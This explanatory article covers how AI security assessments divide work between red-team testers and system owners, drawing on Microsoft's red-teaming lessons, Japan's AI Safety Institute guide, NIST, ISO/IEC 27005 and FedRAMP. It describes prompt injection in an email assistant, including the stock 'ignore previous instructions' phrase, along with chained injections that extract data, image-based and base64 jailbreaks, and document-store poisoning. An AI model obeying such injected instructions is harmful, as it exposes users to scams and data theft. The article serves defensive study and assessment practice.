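# Who finds and who fixes: separating vulnerability discovery from risk treatment in AI security assessments

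## What is the difference between a vulnerability, a risk and a decision about a risk?

In a security assessment of an AI system, an organisation works out how somebody could attack the system, how much harm would follow, and what to do about it. The system may be a chatbot, an agent that writes code or a classifier that reads medical images, together with the filters, databases and user accounts around it. A test mostly shows whether an attack works, although people often use "testing" to mean the whole assessment. The organisation must also judge whether the attack matters to it, and somebody with authority must decide on a response. Many organisations therefore have one team look for weaknesses and leave the rest to the people who run the system or answer for its risks. Security specialists distinguish these jobs using terms that mostly predate today's AI systems.

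### An assistant that reads email

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on several years of attacking Microsoft's own AI products and includes a simple example that illustrates most of the terms. An assistant summarises a user's email using a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. A scammer sends the user a message containing a hidden instruction to ignore previous instructions and output a link. The assistant reads the message along with the rest of the inbox and puts the link in its summary, where the user may click on it.

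The attack works because the model receives both the developer's instructions and the contents of the inbox as text, and language models often struggle to tell the two apart. This is a form of prompt injection, in which text placed in a language model's input makes it follow an attacker's instructions. Here the text arrives inside someone else's document, so the user does nothing wrong and may never see the text.

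Bullwinkel and colleagues record the actor, the weakness and the impact of an attack as separate items. Here the actor is the scammer, and the weakness is the model's poor ability to tell instructions from data. The impact depends on where the link leads. One link might steal the user's data and another might install malware, even though the assistant behaves identically in both cases.

### The vocabulary

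A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that someone could exploit to cause harm. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists more than a dozen definitions from its own publications in its glossary entry for *vulnerability*. Most cover weaknesses in procedures and internal controls as well as in the system itself, though one covers only errors in computer software. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which handles reports of software flaws, defines the term more broadly in *Vulnerability*, as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy. The possible causes include design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems. This definition fits the email assistant better than the one limited to software errors, because every component may work as its engineers intended. The problem comes from connecting a model that follows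 instructions to a mailbox that any stranger can write to.

A threat is a circumstance or event that could do harm, such as a scammer sending the message. NIST's *threat* entry mostly uses the word in this sense and lists the ways harm can occur: unauthorised access, destruction, disclosure or modification of information, and denial of service. Distinguishing threats from vulnerabilities is useful in practice because an organisation can address its vulnerabilities but can rarely stop the scammers.

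A finding is a tester's documented claim, with evidence, that a vulnerability exists. The claim can be wrong, for example if the tester misread an output or attacked a configuration that no customer uses. Severity is how bad a vulnerability is technically, before anyone considers the particular deployment. The injection has the same severity in two identical copies of the email assistant, even if one reads invented messages in a laboratory and the other reads a finance department's mail.

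It does not carry the same risk. Risk is the likelihood of a harmful event combined with its consequences in a particular deployment. The usual wording in NIST's *risk* entry makes it "typically a function of" adverse impact and likelihood, or in symbols

R = f(L, C)

where L is the likelihood and C the consequences. Many organisations multiply the two, but nothing in the definition requires that. One of the wordings that NIST collects also breaks likelihood down: it depends on how easy the weakness is to exploit and on how often attackers are currently going after the thing in question. A tester can learn a good deal about ease of exploitation from the system alone, whereas the frequency of attack is a fact about the outside world.

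Sources define these terms differently. *Risk management* (ISO 31000), a 2018 standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes good effects as well as bad ones. One NIST publication uses "threat" for the likelihood or frequency of a harmful event, which is roughly what the other sources call "likelihood". Two assessments can therefore use the same word for different quantities, so anyone comparing them has to check how each defines its terms.

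Residual risk is the risk that remains after the organisation has responded. NIST's *residual risk* entry defines it both as what remains after security measures and as what remains after the organisation has documented and performed its risk responses. The second definition is more useful here because some responses, such as buying insurance, involve no security measure.

### From identification to treatment

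ISO 31000 is a general standard for managing any sort of risk. ISO describes a companion standard, ISO/IEC 27005, as an adaptation of those principles to information security. The current edition of ISO/IEC 27005 is ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022). In both standards, risk assessment consists of identification, analysis and evaluation, and is followed by treatment.

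Before it looks for vulnerabilities, assesses risks or decides how to treat them, the organisation sets the scope and writes down its criteria, including how much risk it will accept. ISO/IEC put the acceptance criteria before the assessment. This order seems sensible because a company that sets its tolerance only after reading an awkward finding can choose a limit that lets the finding pass.

For the email assistant, the stages would go roughly like this.

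1. **Identification.** Someone describes what could happen: a scammer's message leads the assistant to show an employee a malicious link, and the employee's data leaks. ISO/IEC 27005 also calls for a named risk owner at this point, meaning the person with authority to accept the risk or to pay for its treatment.
2. **Analysis.** The organisation estimates the consequences and the likelihood, and from them a level of risk.
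3. **Evaluation.** It compares that level with the criteria it wrote down earlier, and ranks the risk against the others waiting for attention.
4. **Treatment.** It chooses a response, works out which controls the response needs, and writes a plan. The risk owner approves the plan and accepts the residual risk.

A finding is an input to this process and does not replace any stage of it. "The model obeys instructions hidden in email" describes a weakness. It becomes a risk in the ISO sense once somebody adds an event, a consequence and some idea of their likelihood. ISO also stresses that new knowledge can lead an organisation to revise earlier steps of the process, so a risk that an owner accepted in spring may return to analysis in autumn.

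Treatment has four options. eGA's *Risk Treatment and Security Controls*, teaching material from Estonia's e-Governance Academy, takes them from the 2018 edition of ISO/IEC 27005 as modification, avoidance, sharing and retention. In plainer words:

- **Reduce** the risk by adding, removing or changing controls, for example by stripping every link from the assistant's summaries.
- **Avoid** it by giving up the activity that creates it, which here means removing the summary feature.
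- **Share** it with another party, such as an insurer who will bear part of the loss.
- **Accept** it, which means that the risk owner knowingly keeps the risk as it stands.

ISO defines a control as any measure that maintains or modifies risk, and warns that controls may not always have the effect their designers assumed, which is a reason to test again after a fix. ISO27001security, a site that reviews the standards in this family, notes that the 2022 edition of the guidance mentions three of the four treatment options (avoidance, sharing and acceptance) only in passing. An organisation working from that text alone could easily come to think of treatment as a search for controls, and might not consider removing the feature.

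A third edition of ISO's *Risk management* had reached the committee-draft stage by June 2026, and the Serbian standards institute's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* lists a July 9, 2026 proposal for a new version of ISO/IEC 27005. The published editions are still those of 2018 and 2022, respectively.

### Scanning, penetration testing and red teaming

Customers and suppliers use the names of the security tests loosely, so a customer can pay for one test and receive another. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US non-profit that publishes security controls, complains that people use the first two terms interchangeably. CIS describes vulnerability testing as automated scanning, sometimes with a person checking the results for false positives. A scanner run against the email assistant would send a set of known injection messages and list the ones that appeared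 to succeed.

Scanning products often include features for the work that follows a scan. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *vulnerability scanning tools and services* treats detection, triage and remediation as separate functions. It describes the remediation function as advising on fixes and verifying them, which leaves someone else to make the fixes.

Penetration testers exploit the weaknesses to learn how far an attacker could get and which data or business processes the attack could reach. The US government's catalogue of security controls, as reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, calls for testers with demonstrable skills who work within set limits of time, resources and skill. A tester who fails to get in during two weeks has therefore shown only that two weeks were not enough for that tester. In one Microsoft operation, according to Bullwinkel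 and colleagues, the team first used prompt injections in a little-used language to discover a system's internal functions. It then planted an injection that made the system write a script calling those functions, and finally ran the script to extract private user data. A scanner that tried each injection separately could have missed their combined effect.

A red team tests a system by acting as an attacker would. Its members also exploit vulnerabilities, but according to CIS they focus on imitating the methods of specific attackers to see how well the organisation's whole environment withstands them. When testing the email assistant, a red team might act as a fraud gang that wants a payment, and would use the injection only if it were the easiest way in.

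The term "red teaming" has a broader meaning for AI systems. Bullwinkel and colleagues also act as ordinary users who run into failures without meaning any harm, and they look for harmful content as well as security breaches. They observe that organisations use "AI red teaming" for work ranging from security assessments with penetration testing to evaluations of the generative features alone. Readers therefore learn little from the label and have to look at what the testers did.

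### Three claims about one attack

Suppose a tester has reported the injection against the email assistant, and in the meeting that follows people say "the attack works", "the attack matters here" and "we will remove the feature". These statements can sound like the same point made with increasing alarm.

"The attack works" is a claim about how a system behaves under stated conditions. To support it, a tester needs skill, access, a record of the attempts and permission to test, but no further authority. Others can check the claim by repeating the attack.

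Whether the attack matters in this deployment depends on facts that the tester may not have, such as whose mailboxes the assistant reads, whether a mail filter catches such messages first, and whether the assistant can send mail and open files or only write summaries. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of one language model used both as a creative writing aid and to summarise patient records, where the medical use plainly carries more risk. Somebody who knows the deployment has to supply these facts, however good the tester is.

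A decision about a risk, such as "We will remove the feature", is a commitment, and no experiment can show it to be true or false. The person who makes it has to weigh the harm against what users would lose, and must have the authority to remove the feature. A tester who writes "remove this feature" in a report is making a recommendation.

A vulnerability doesn't always pose a significant risk, and the decision about a risk doesn't depend only on its initial size. The attack may work in a pilot where ten employees read invented mail, yet pose no risk that matters to anyone. In the finance department it may pose a serious risk, but the risk owner may still keep the feature because stripping out links brings the risk under the company's limit. A product manager may also drop a feature that hardly anyone uses because of one weak finding, before anyone has estimated the risk, and this can be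 a good decision.

### Where AI systems fit the scheme badly

The ISO scheme covers any kind of risk, so it still applies when the system contains a language model. Two habits that security teams carry over from ordinary software work less well there.

For a language model, "the attack works" is usually a claim about how often it works. A missing password check generally lets an intruder in every time, but a language model usually picks each next word by a weighted random draw, so the same malicious email can produce the scammer's link on one run and a harmless summary on the next. Even when the draw is fixed, a small change in the surrounding messages may change the result. Testers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed under stated conditions. A low rate can still mean a high likelihood of harm, because email costs almost nothing to send. If the malicious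 email had a 1% chance of working on each independent attempt, a scammer who sent it a hundred times would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

The other habit is to expect a patch, which isn't possible for some weaknesses in AI models. In ordinary software, an engineer can often find the faulty lines, replace them and ship the correction. But two of the case studies that Bullwinkel and colleagues report list the weakness as insufficient safety training. One concerned a model that takes both images and text. It usually refused to produce illegal content when the testers asked in text, but often complied when they laid the same sort of instruction over an image. There is no line of code to correct in such a case, because the behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers produced by training. The developer can train the model further or build controls around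 it, but can't be sure that either will close the gap, and a single weakness may need several mitigations.

The weakness can also be hard to separate from what makes the product useful. While testing Microsoft's Phi-3 models, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the larger ones were generally better at following user instructions. They suggest that following instructions well may also make models easier to jailbreak, which means using carefully written prompts to get around their safety training. An email assistant that followed instructions less closely might be safer, but its users might find it worse. The risk owner has to decide how much usefulness to give up for safety, even though this looks like a technical question.

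New abilities can also create new weaknesses. Larger models can often read base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, while a smaller model may be unable to read it and so be immune to instructions written that way. If the company behind the email assistant replaces its small model with a larger one, an earlier test in which encoded instructions failed becomes weak evidence that they will still fail, even if the rest of the application is unchanged.

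## Which steps belong to the testers and which to the owners of the system?

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe Microsoft's AI red team, which dates from 2018, as responsible only for identifying risks, while the product teams have the resources to develop mitigations. A product team is the system owner here, the unit answerable for building and running the system under test. If the email assistant were tested, the red team would demonstrate the injection, and the engineers who built the assistant would work out how to stop it.

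One red team serves many product teams this way. By October 2024 it had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. It could no longer do all the testing by hand, so it built PyRIT, an open-source toolkit that automates parts of the work. A team testing that many products would struggle to learn each one well enough to fix it.

For each attack, the red team records the steps needed to reproduce it. Engineers who have never seen the attack can follow these steps to observe the failure themselves. Where possible, the team also matches the attack's methods to ATT&CK and ATLAS, two public catalogues of attack techniques from the non-profit MITRE.

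The red team still makes some judgements about risk, because it has to choose which weaknesses to look for. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from a possible harm and working back to the attacks that could cause it. Testers therefore ask early on what the system can do and where people will use it. They skip attacks they expect to be a waste of effort, so their findings won't cover those attacks. For harmful content, the red team defines the categories of harm together with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, so people outside the team help decide what counts as a failure.

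If testers find vulnerabilities and product teams fix them, somebody still has to judge how much each finding matters, decide which to fix first and approve whatever risk remains. Japan's public institute for AI safety has published a procedure that names a responsible person for most of these jobs.

### Who takes part in the Japanese procedure

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) breaks a test into 15 steps. It applies to systems that contain a large language model and covers harmful and unfair output as well as security. The institute published the first edition in September 2024 and version 1.10 in March 2025. Version 1.10 was still the latest in August 2026, but the institute had updated its companion guide on what to evaluate, *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2026), to version 1.20 in July 2026. Testers take their evaluation criteria from the companion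 guide, so an organisation that uses both should check that they still match.

The red team has two kinds of member. An "attack planner/conductor" designs the attacks, carries them out and reports the results. Experts on the system, including data scientists and people who know the field in which customers will use it, give advice. For a medical system, the field experts might be doctors, pharmacists, nurses and medical lawyers.

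The guide calls the system owner the "development and provision manager". This manager gives the red team information about the system and a place to test it, and is later responsible for the improvement plan. Senior executives approve the test at the start and the plan at the end. The information security, information systems and risk management departments contribute at several points.

The attack planner must be independent of the manager, and an organisation without enough skilled people can hire an outside firm for the role. The institute still wants the manager to take an active part throughout, because the testers need to know how the system works and what the business stands to lose.

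### Commissioning and planning the test

In step 1, the manager or one of the security and systems departments writes a proposal for the executives. It covers the purpose of the test, the system, the threats to it, the schedule, the cost and the people. In step 2, the manager secures the budget, assigns staff and obtains tools. If an outside firm runs the attacks, the institute recommends a contract that deals with confidential information, forbids subcontracting and allows audits where necessary.

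The manager whose system will be attacked therefore pays for and staffs the attack. The institute recognises this problem and advises that the manager's involvement in setting the scope and duration should not compromise the planner's independence. But a manager who preferred an easy test could still budget for a short one. The main protection is that the executives see the proposal before the test starts, but they may not know how long a serious test takes.

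The red team takes over in step 3 and writes the test plan. The planner collects diagrams of the system, traces how text enters and leaves the language model, and lists the plug-ins, their permissions and the existing defences. The tests depend heavily on where each component came from. If the company rents a commercial model, the testers can usually only send it inputs and study the outputs (black-box testing). If the company developed the model itself, they can look inside it and sometimes tailor an attack to its settings.

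The plan also sets how much proof the testers will seek. They may point out that an attack is possible, give evidence that it would probably succeed, or confirm that it does succeed. A reader who doesn't know which the plan called for could easily mistake a plausible attack for a demonstrated one.

Step 4 is to prepare the environment. The manager helps the red team get accounts, access keys and logs. The red team can ask for temporary changes to the monitoring, because the attacks may set off many alarms. It also warns anyone whose systems the test might affect. In step 5, everyone agrees on what to do if something goes wrong, including when to stop the test. They also prepare for a real attack during the exercise, which staff might otherwise dismiss as part of the test.

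### Choosing what to attack

The testers choose their targets together with the owner's side. In step 6, they jointly write risk scenarios, each describing what could go wrong in the system, where the threat would arise and what the effects would be. This step overlaps heavily with risk identification as ISO defines it, and it happens before anyone launches an attack.

An annex to the guide describes how the Japan AI Safety Institute tried the procedure on a chatbot that answers employees' questions about internal business data. The chatbot uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component finds relevant passages in the company's documents and the language model receives them along with the question. The example final report lists two kinds of information to protect, the company's know-how and personal data. This single trial shows that people can follow the steps and produce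 the documents, but it provides little evidence about whether the division of labour makes systems safer.

The participants in step 6 fill in different columns of a shared spreadsheet:

- The attack planner names the parts of the system that cause concern, the attacks that might work there and the risks that could follow.
- Data scientists and the security and systems departments judge how feasible each attack is, what conditions it needs and how badly it would affect the system.
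- The manager, experts in the field and the risk management department describe the damage to the business.
- The whole group discusses the overall risk, and the leader of the red team decides whether to test the scenario and records the reason.

The team wrote seven scenarios for the chatbot. In one, a malicious prompt gets around the system's intended behaviour and extracts confidential information. In another, somebody plants false data in the document collection so that the chatbot misleads the employees who rely on it. The rest include a denial-of-service attack, which overloads the system until it stops, and a data leak caused by an administrator who, without bad intent, uploads a document that users shouldn't see.

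The annex offers a simple way to combine the judgements. The group gives the feasibility of the attack and the impact on the system a score from 1 (low) to 3 (high) each, and adds them:

overall score = feasibility + impact

A total of 5 or 6 is high and requires action in the current system. A total of 3 or 4 is medium, and the organisation can act now or wait until it next replaces the system. A total of 2 is low and requires no action in the current system. Planting false data scores 2 for feasibility, because the attacker needs access to the process that updates the documents, and 3 for impact, because it undermines the reliability of the whole system. The total of 5 is high. The institute presents the method as one example and leaves organisations free to use another.

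The team did not test one of the seven scenarios, in which employees use the chatbot to read documents they have no permission to open. The spreadsheet shows that the team lowered the feasibility to low because nobody managed access rights in that environment. This presumably means that there were no separate permissions for an attacker to bypass. On the annex's scale, low feasibility and high impact add up to 4, which is medium, and a note in the spreadsheet gives medium as the threshold for testing. The team nevertheless recorded the risk as "medium to low".

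That may have been a reasonable use of limited time. It also shows how much the participants can decide before testing begins. The planner attacks the system independently of the manager, but the manager and their colleagues help estimate the risks that determine which attacks take place. The red team's leader has the final say, which gives the testers some protection if the manager argues that a worrying scenario is unrealistic.

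### Carrying out the attacks

Steps 7 to 10 belong almost entirely to the testers. In step 7, the planner turns each risk scenario into an attack scenario, which specifies the environment to target, the way in and the combination of techniques.

Step 8 has three stages. The testers first send large numbers of prepared prompts to the language model alone, mostly with automated tools, to see which kinds of attack look promising. The tools produce many false positives, so an expert has to check the candidates by hand. The planner then works out what output from the model would make another component do something harmful, and works backwards to an input that could produce that output. Finally, the testers run the full sequence against the whole system and adjust the inputs based on its responses. Because the model's behaviour varies from run to run, the institute recommends trying the same input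 several times.

Suppose a company has connected the email assistant to its calendar. The first stage might show that the model often follows instructions written in a foreign language. The testers would still have to find out whether an email with such an instruction could make the assistant delete a meeting, since a filter or a permission check could stop the attack.

In step 9, the testers keep records of the attacks. For manual attacks, the institute suggests routing the traffic through a proxy, an intermediate server that captures every input, and taking screenshots when an attack succeeds. The records support the report and make it possible to repeat the attack after the fix. In step 10, the planner announces that the attacks are over and asks the departments concerned to restore any defences they relaxed and close the temporary accounts, since a forgotten test account would itself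 be a vulnerability.

### One test and two reports

The work passes from the testers to the system's owners between steps 12 and 13. In step 11, the planner analyses the results, checking with the manager and the technical departments which conditions each vulnerability depends on and discussing the damage it might cause.

In step 12, the planner writes the results report. For each successful attack, the report gives the purpose, the actual inputs and responses, the reason for counting the attack as a success, the risk from the system's perspective, and whether the system's operators noticed. The planner also adds possible remedies. The manager and other departments then check the report for factual errors. According to the annex, they should leave the analysis of business impact for later.

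The manager writes the final report in step 13, using the results report as the main source. It covers the effect on the business, the likelihood of a successful attack, the likely damage and the organisation's ability to respond. It also proposes a direction for improvements, taking into account how the system operates and when the company plans to offer the service. If necessary, the manager presents the final report to the executives.

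The institute's example for the scenario stage shows why the two reports can read so differently. Suppose a language model writes operating-system commands and another component executes them. A malicious prompt could make the model write any command. At the system level, this may shut down or destroy the whole system. At the business level, the company could lose sales, and it could also face a damaged reputation, a falling share price and shareholder lawsuits. The planner can demonstrate that the command runs but usually has no special knowledge of the company's sales.

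Under this arrangement, the executives may learn about a product's weaknesses mainly from its manager, who has an obvious reason to describe them mildly. The security and systems departments provide some protection, because they can also review the testers' report and would notice if the final version left out an important finding. An organisation that wanted more protection could send both reports to the executives.

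When the red team finds a serious and urgent vulnerability, it must tell the people concerned at once, without waiting for either report, using the contacts agreed in step 5. Those people then begin to consider countermeasures immediately. If the testers found that one email could make the assistant forward payroll files to a stranger, the manager should hear about it that day. The owner's side still chooses the response. But the testers must decide what is urgent, which is a small risk judgement made before the manager has assessed the business impact.

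### The improvement plan and the end of the red team

In step 14, the manager draws up the improvement plan and sets priorities by urgency and risk. The institute suggests starting with emergency measures, then making provisional changes and then more fundamental ones. For the email assistant, the company might switch off links the same afternoon, add a filter the following week and later redesign how the assistant handles outside text. The plan can also change how people work, for example by requiring a second person to approve documents before they go into the chatbot's collection.

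The manager consults other departments before asking for approval. The security and systems departments advise on the schedule and on whether the measures are feasible and effective. The risk management department considers whether the measures would reduce the business risk enough. Once executives approve the plan, it is final and the red team is dissolved.

For this step, the institute lists only improvements to the system or the organisation, and not avoiding, sharing or accepting a risk. The main guide calls corrective measures essential even for vulnerabilities that cause no direct harm, because an attacker could use them as stepping stones. The scale in the annex, however, allows an organisation to leave a low risk alone. A manager could therefore cite the annex to justify leaving a minor finding unfixed, even if a tester cited the main guide against it.

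The guide also has no separate role for a risk owner. The executives come closest, because when they approve a plan that leaves some weaknesses in place, they are in effect accepting the residual risk. None of the 15 steps requires them to say so. An organisation that also follows ISO/IEC 27005 would have to add a statement of acceptance that names the person accepting the risk.

In step 15, the follow-up, executives review progress at their meetings, and the manager's side checks the new settings, reviews documents or arranges another round of red teaming if it seems necessary. The original testers have gone by then, so the people who best understood the attack may not be available to check whether the fix works, and the follow-up depends heavily on the records from step 9. Microsoft's red team is permanent, which should make it easier to ask the same testers to look again.

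### How NIST groups the same work

The institute's references include NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary and was first published in 2023. NIST groups the work into four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage) instead of assigning it to job titles. Govern includes documenting who is responsible for what, and Map establishes the context in which people will use the system.

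NIST's Measure function covers testing, risk analysis and risk monitoring. NIST says regular assessments should involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. This resembles the Japanese rule that the attack planner must be independent of the manager.

In NIST's Manage function, the organisation uses the results to decide whether development or deployment should go ahead. It then ranks the risks for treatment by impact, likelihood and available resources, and plans its responses. NIST lists much the same four response options as ISO/IEC 27005 and calls for a record of the residual risks. None of the 15 Japanese steps is a decision on whether to release the system, even though the institute expects the first test before release.

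NIST's Measure function includes analysing the risk as well as finding the weakness, so giving Measure to the testers and Manage to the system owner would divide the work differently from both Microsoft and the Japanese guide. The stated task of Microsoft's red team is only to identify risks, and in the Japanese guide the manager weighs the business impact in step 13. A company that adopts NIST's functions still has to decide who analyses the risk.

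### The stages side by side

The table follows the Japanese procedure, because it assigns the work in the most detail. "Owner" means the development and provision manager.

| Stage | Process | Input | Output | Responsible party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioning (steps 1–2) | Propose, fund and staff the test | Reasons for testing, known threats, cost estimate | Approved proposal, budget and red team | Owner, or the security or systems department, proposes; owner funds and staffs; executives approve |
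| Planning (steps 3–5) | Study the system, set the scope, prepare access and agree what to do in an emergency | System diagrams, component details, existing defences | Test plan, test environment and escalation path | Testers, with help from the owner |
| Choosing scenarios (step 6) | Estimate what could go wrong and select what to test | Knowledge of attacks, the system and the business | Risk scenarios with ratings and reasons | Testers lead; owner and other departments contribute |
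| Attack (steps 7–10) | Design attacks, run them, keep records and restore the system | Selected risk scenarios | Logs, inputs, outputs and screenshots | Testers |
| Reporting findings (steps 11–12) | Analyse the results and check the facts | Attack records | Results report with suggested remedies | Testers write; owner and other departments check facts |
| Evaluating risk (step 13) | Assess likelihood and business impact | Results report and knowledge of the business | Final report | Owner |
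| Planning treatment (step 14) | Set priorities and choose measures | Final report and advice from other departments | Approved improvement plan | Owner drafts; executives approve |
| Remediation and follow-up (steps 14–15) | Carry out the measures, check them and test again if necessary | Improvement plan and attack records | Changed system, progress reports and any new test results | Owner carries out; executives review |

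## Why separate testing from risk decisions, and how far can they be separated?

Microsoft and the Japan AI Safety Institute both assign attacks to one group and repairs to another. People defend this division for several reasons. The owner of a system may not want to find its flaws, and people tend to judge their own repairs poorly. Testers seldom know what a failure would cost the business, and attacking requires different skills and funding from repairing. These reasons call for different degrees of separation. Some require testers to report to a different boss, while others could be addressed by briefing the testers better.

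### A reason not to find the flaw

An engineer who finds a serious weakness in her own product usually creates more work for herself, and perhaps a delay she will have to explain. Even an honest engineer may therefore try the obvious attacks, see them fail and stop early.

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, describe how such pressure works in practice. They interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI systems or worked closely with testers, including company staff, contractors and five university researchers. The interviews averaged 46 minutes, excluding two early ones used to refine the questions.

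The study has limits. The researchers recruited people online and asked them to suggest others, a method that tends to reach people who know one another. More than half of the participants had less than a year of red-teaming experience, and much of their work concerned harmful content more than security. The researchers heard mostly the testers' side of each dispute. The interviews can show that a problem occurs and how it unfolds, but not how common it is.

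Eleven participants described tests that began only after developers had built the software, and four described tests just before release, when a deep flaw is expensive to correct. One contractor said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the blue team (the defenders) should win because this would save trouble later.

Another contractor's team attacked a weather prediction system and paused the sensors connected to its AI. The managers at first liked the team's fake disaster reports and thought they might work as social media promotion. As the attacks went on, the managers became furious and ordered the team to stop. The flaw was in the system's architecture, and the defenders had no way to repair it.

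Both men worked for outside testing firms, but that did not protect them. Whoever commissions a test can usually end it. The worry about motives is therefore well founded, but moving testers to another team does little about it unless someone other than the system owner controls their budget, their access and the decision to stop testing.

### Judging one's own work

Someone who builds a filter has certain attacks in mind and will probably test it against those. Similarly, one participant in the study by Ren and colleagues said that testers who know how the developers trained a model look for bugs that follow from the training method, and so run into defences the developers have already prepared. This can happen even if everyone sincerely wants to find the flaws.

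Ordinary computer security has had rules on assessors' independence for years. One is provision CA-2(1) of NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue of controls that covers penetration testing. Independent assessors must have no actual or apparent conflicts of interest over the system's development, operation or management. They may not assess their own work, act as managers or employees of the organisation they serve, or become advocates for it.

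A second provision, CA-8(1), applies the same principle to penetration testers, according to STIG Viewer's *Independent Penetration Testing Agent or Team*. Open Security Architecture lists CA-8(1) under the "High" baseline, the set of controls for systems where a breach would do the most damage. NIST leaves the degree of independence to a risk assessment, so an organisation must judge the risk before it can choose its testers.

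NIST allows assessors from another part of the same organisation, so a permanent internal red team could qualify as independent in this sense. For hired assessors, independence depends partly on whether the system owner stays out of the contracting or cannot influence their impartiality. In the Japanese procedure, the system's manager funds and staffs the test, so it would need some extra safeguard to meet this condition.

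Small organisations may have nobody outside the owner's chain of command to do the testing. NIST lets them use insiders if independent experts review the results for completeness and accuracy. This is a sensible compromise, although a reviewer will spot a badly supported finding much more easily than an attack that nobody tried.

For US federal systems, NIST also separates accepting risk from both testing and repair. The system's plan of action records the intended repairs, and a senior "authorizing official" decides whether the system may operate and explicitly accepts the risk. This official oversees the budget or is responsible for the work that the system supports, so the role is close to that of the risk owner in ISO/IEC 27005. The official also decides how independent the assessors must be.

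The Aerospace Corporation gives the usual justification for such rules, which is that independent assessment reduces bias and uncovers blind spots in internal reviews. This rationale is plausible, but it doesn't measure how many more flaws independent assessors find.

### May an assessor give advice?

If nobody should assess their own work, testers who recommend fixes face a conflict, because once engineers adopt a recommendation, the next test partly assesses the tester's idea. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), through which the US government vets cloud services for its agencies, has had to decide how seriously to take this conflict.

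FedRAMP used to separate assessment from consulting strictly. Under its *3PAO Readiness Assessment Report Guide*, a firm could assess a cloud provider and then become its consultant, but could never assess a provider immediately after consulting for it. A provider that failed its readiness assessment could hire the same firm to help with repairs, but then had to find a different firm for the next assessment.

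FedRAMP's *REV 4 3PAO Readiness Assessment Report Guide* treated a provider's use of a tool owned by its assessor as consulting, which could create a conflict of interest. Knox Systems' vendor guide, *What a 3PAO Does and How to Choose One for FedRAMP Authorization*, describes a two-year bar on assessing a former consulting client.

The rules that FedRAMP launched on June 24, 2026 are more relaxed about advice. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) allows assessors to advise the providers they assess on techniques that would improve security or make the reporting clearer. Providers may ask for and accept such advice unless this is likely to compromise the objectivity and integrity of the assessment. FedRAMP's guidance to assessors states, "Collaboration does not weaken independence." Assessors must still keep enough distance to challenge the provider's claims and report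 disagreements plainly.

It is less clear whether the old bar on consultants still applies. Under a FedRAMP help page from before the change, a provider that has used one firm as an adviser must choose another as its assessor. The new rule concerns advice during an assessment, so both rules could apply. An assessor might then be allowed to suggest a safer configuration in passing, while a firm that had spent months designing the provider's defences would still be barred from assessing them. MeriTalk, a trade publication, reports transition deadlines that run through 2027, and a provider hiring an assessor in the meantime would do well to ask about the bar.

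FedRAMP's new rules also deal with a weakness in the Japanese procedure, where the system's manager writes the final report from the testers' results. The FedRAMP provider similarly puts the assessor's summaries in its own documents, but the assessor must check that the provider hasn't changed their meaning.

FedRAMP's new rules are too recent to have shown whether assessors become more lenient towards fixes they suggested, so the change of policy is not evidence that advice is harmless. The older approach also had a drawback. It barred assessors from returning after they had consulted, which gave those who wanted the next assessment a reason to withhold useful advice about fixes.

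### Consequences, skills and budgets

The interviews give some support to the claim that testers don't understand the business. When Ren and colleagues asked testers whom they were trying to protect, the answers were vague and inconsistent. One tester named people who are quick to believe others, another named teenagers, and a third mentioned only the customers of her company's shopping platform. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers. In another case the whole red team was four part-time interns, and few organisations would want an intern to decide whether to accept a serious risk.

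But testers can overcome this sort of ignorance. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, recommend that before a test begins, red teams estimate the business value of an AI system's assets and how likely attackers are to exploit them. If the testers of the email assistant knew it would read the finance department's mail, they could probably make a reasonable guess at the damage.

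A briefing can't give testers the authority to make risk decisions. If the organisation accepts a risk and the attack then happens, somebody has to answer for the loss, and that person should control the money that could have prevented it. This seems a better reason for keeping the decision away from testers than their supposed ignorance of the business, since it still applies to a tester who knows the business thoroughly.

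Finding and fixing vulnerabilities also take different skills. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an AI video-processing application that relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used video program. The testers found that an attacker could upload a specially made file and make the server contact internal resources that outsiders should not be able to reach. The product's engineers updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment without network access. Finding the vulnerability took knowledge of attacks, while fixing it took permission to change a live service and an understanding of what else depended on FFmpeg.

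Attackers also specialise. Sinha and colleagues draw on a systematic review of 99 papers about AI red teaming and 69 about red teaming in ordinary cybersecurity. None of the cybersecurity papers recorded an attack on an AI component. All the AI papers did, but none reported scanning the system or analysing it for vulnerabilities first.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of team should merge. Their opponents say that AI is fundamentally different from other software and needs its own bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws) and its own centres for handling reports. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the easiest route, whether or not it passes through the model. If they are right, the need for different skills is a reason to hire several specialists, but not to separate them into different teams.

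A small company may not be able to afford much separation. Three of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed were engineers who doubled as testers. Separate budgets may matter more than separate staff. Ren and colleagues also describe companies that are trying to catch up with market leaders and spend their scarce processors on making models more capable. If testing and new features share a budget, the new features will probably get the money.

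### What goes missing at the handover

The strongest practical objection to separation is that a report contains only part of what the testers learned. A tester may have sent the email assistant forty versions of an attack before one worked. She knows which failed attempts came close, and she may suspect that the successful one exploits a wider weakness. An engineer who sees only the successful email might block its exact wording and consider the problem fixed.

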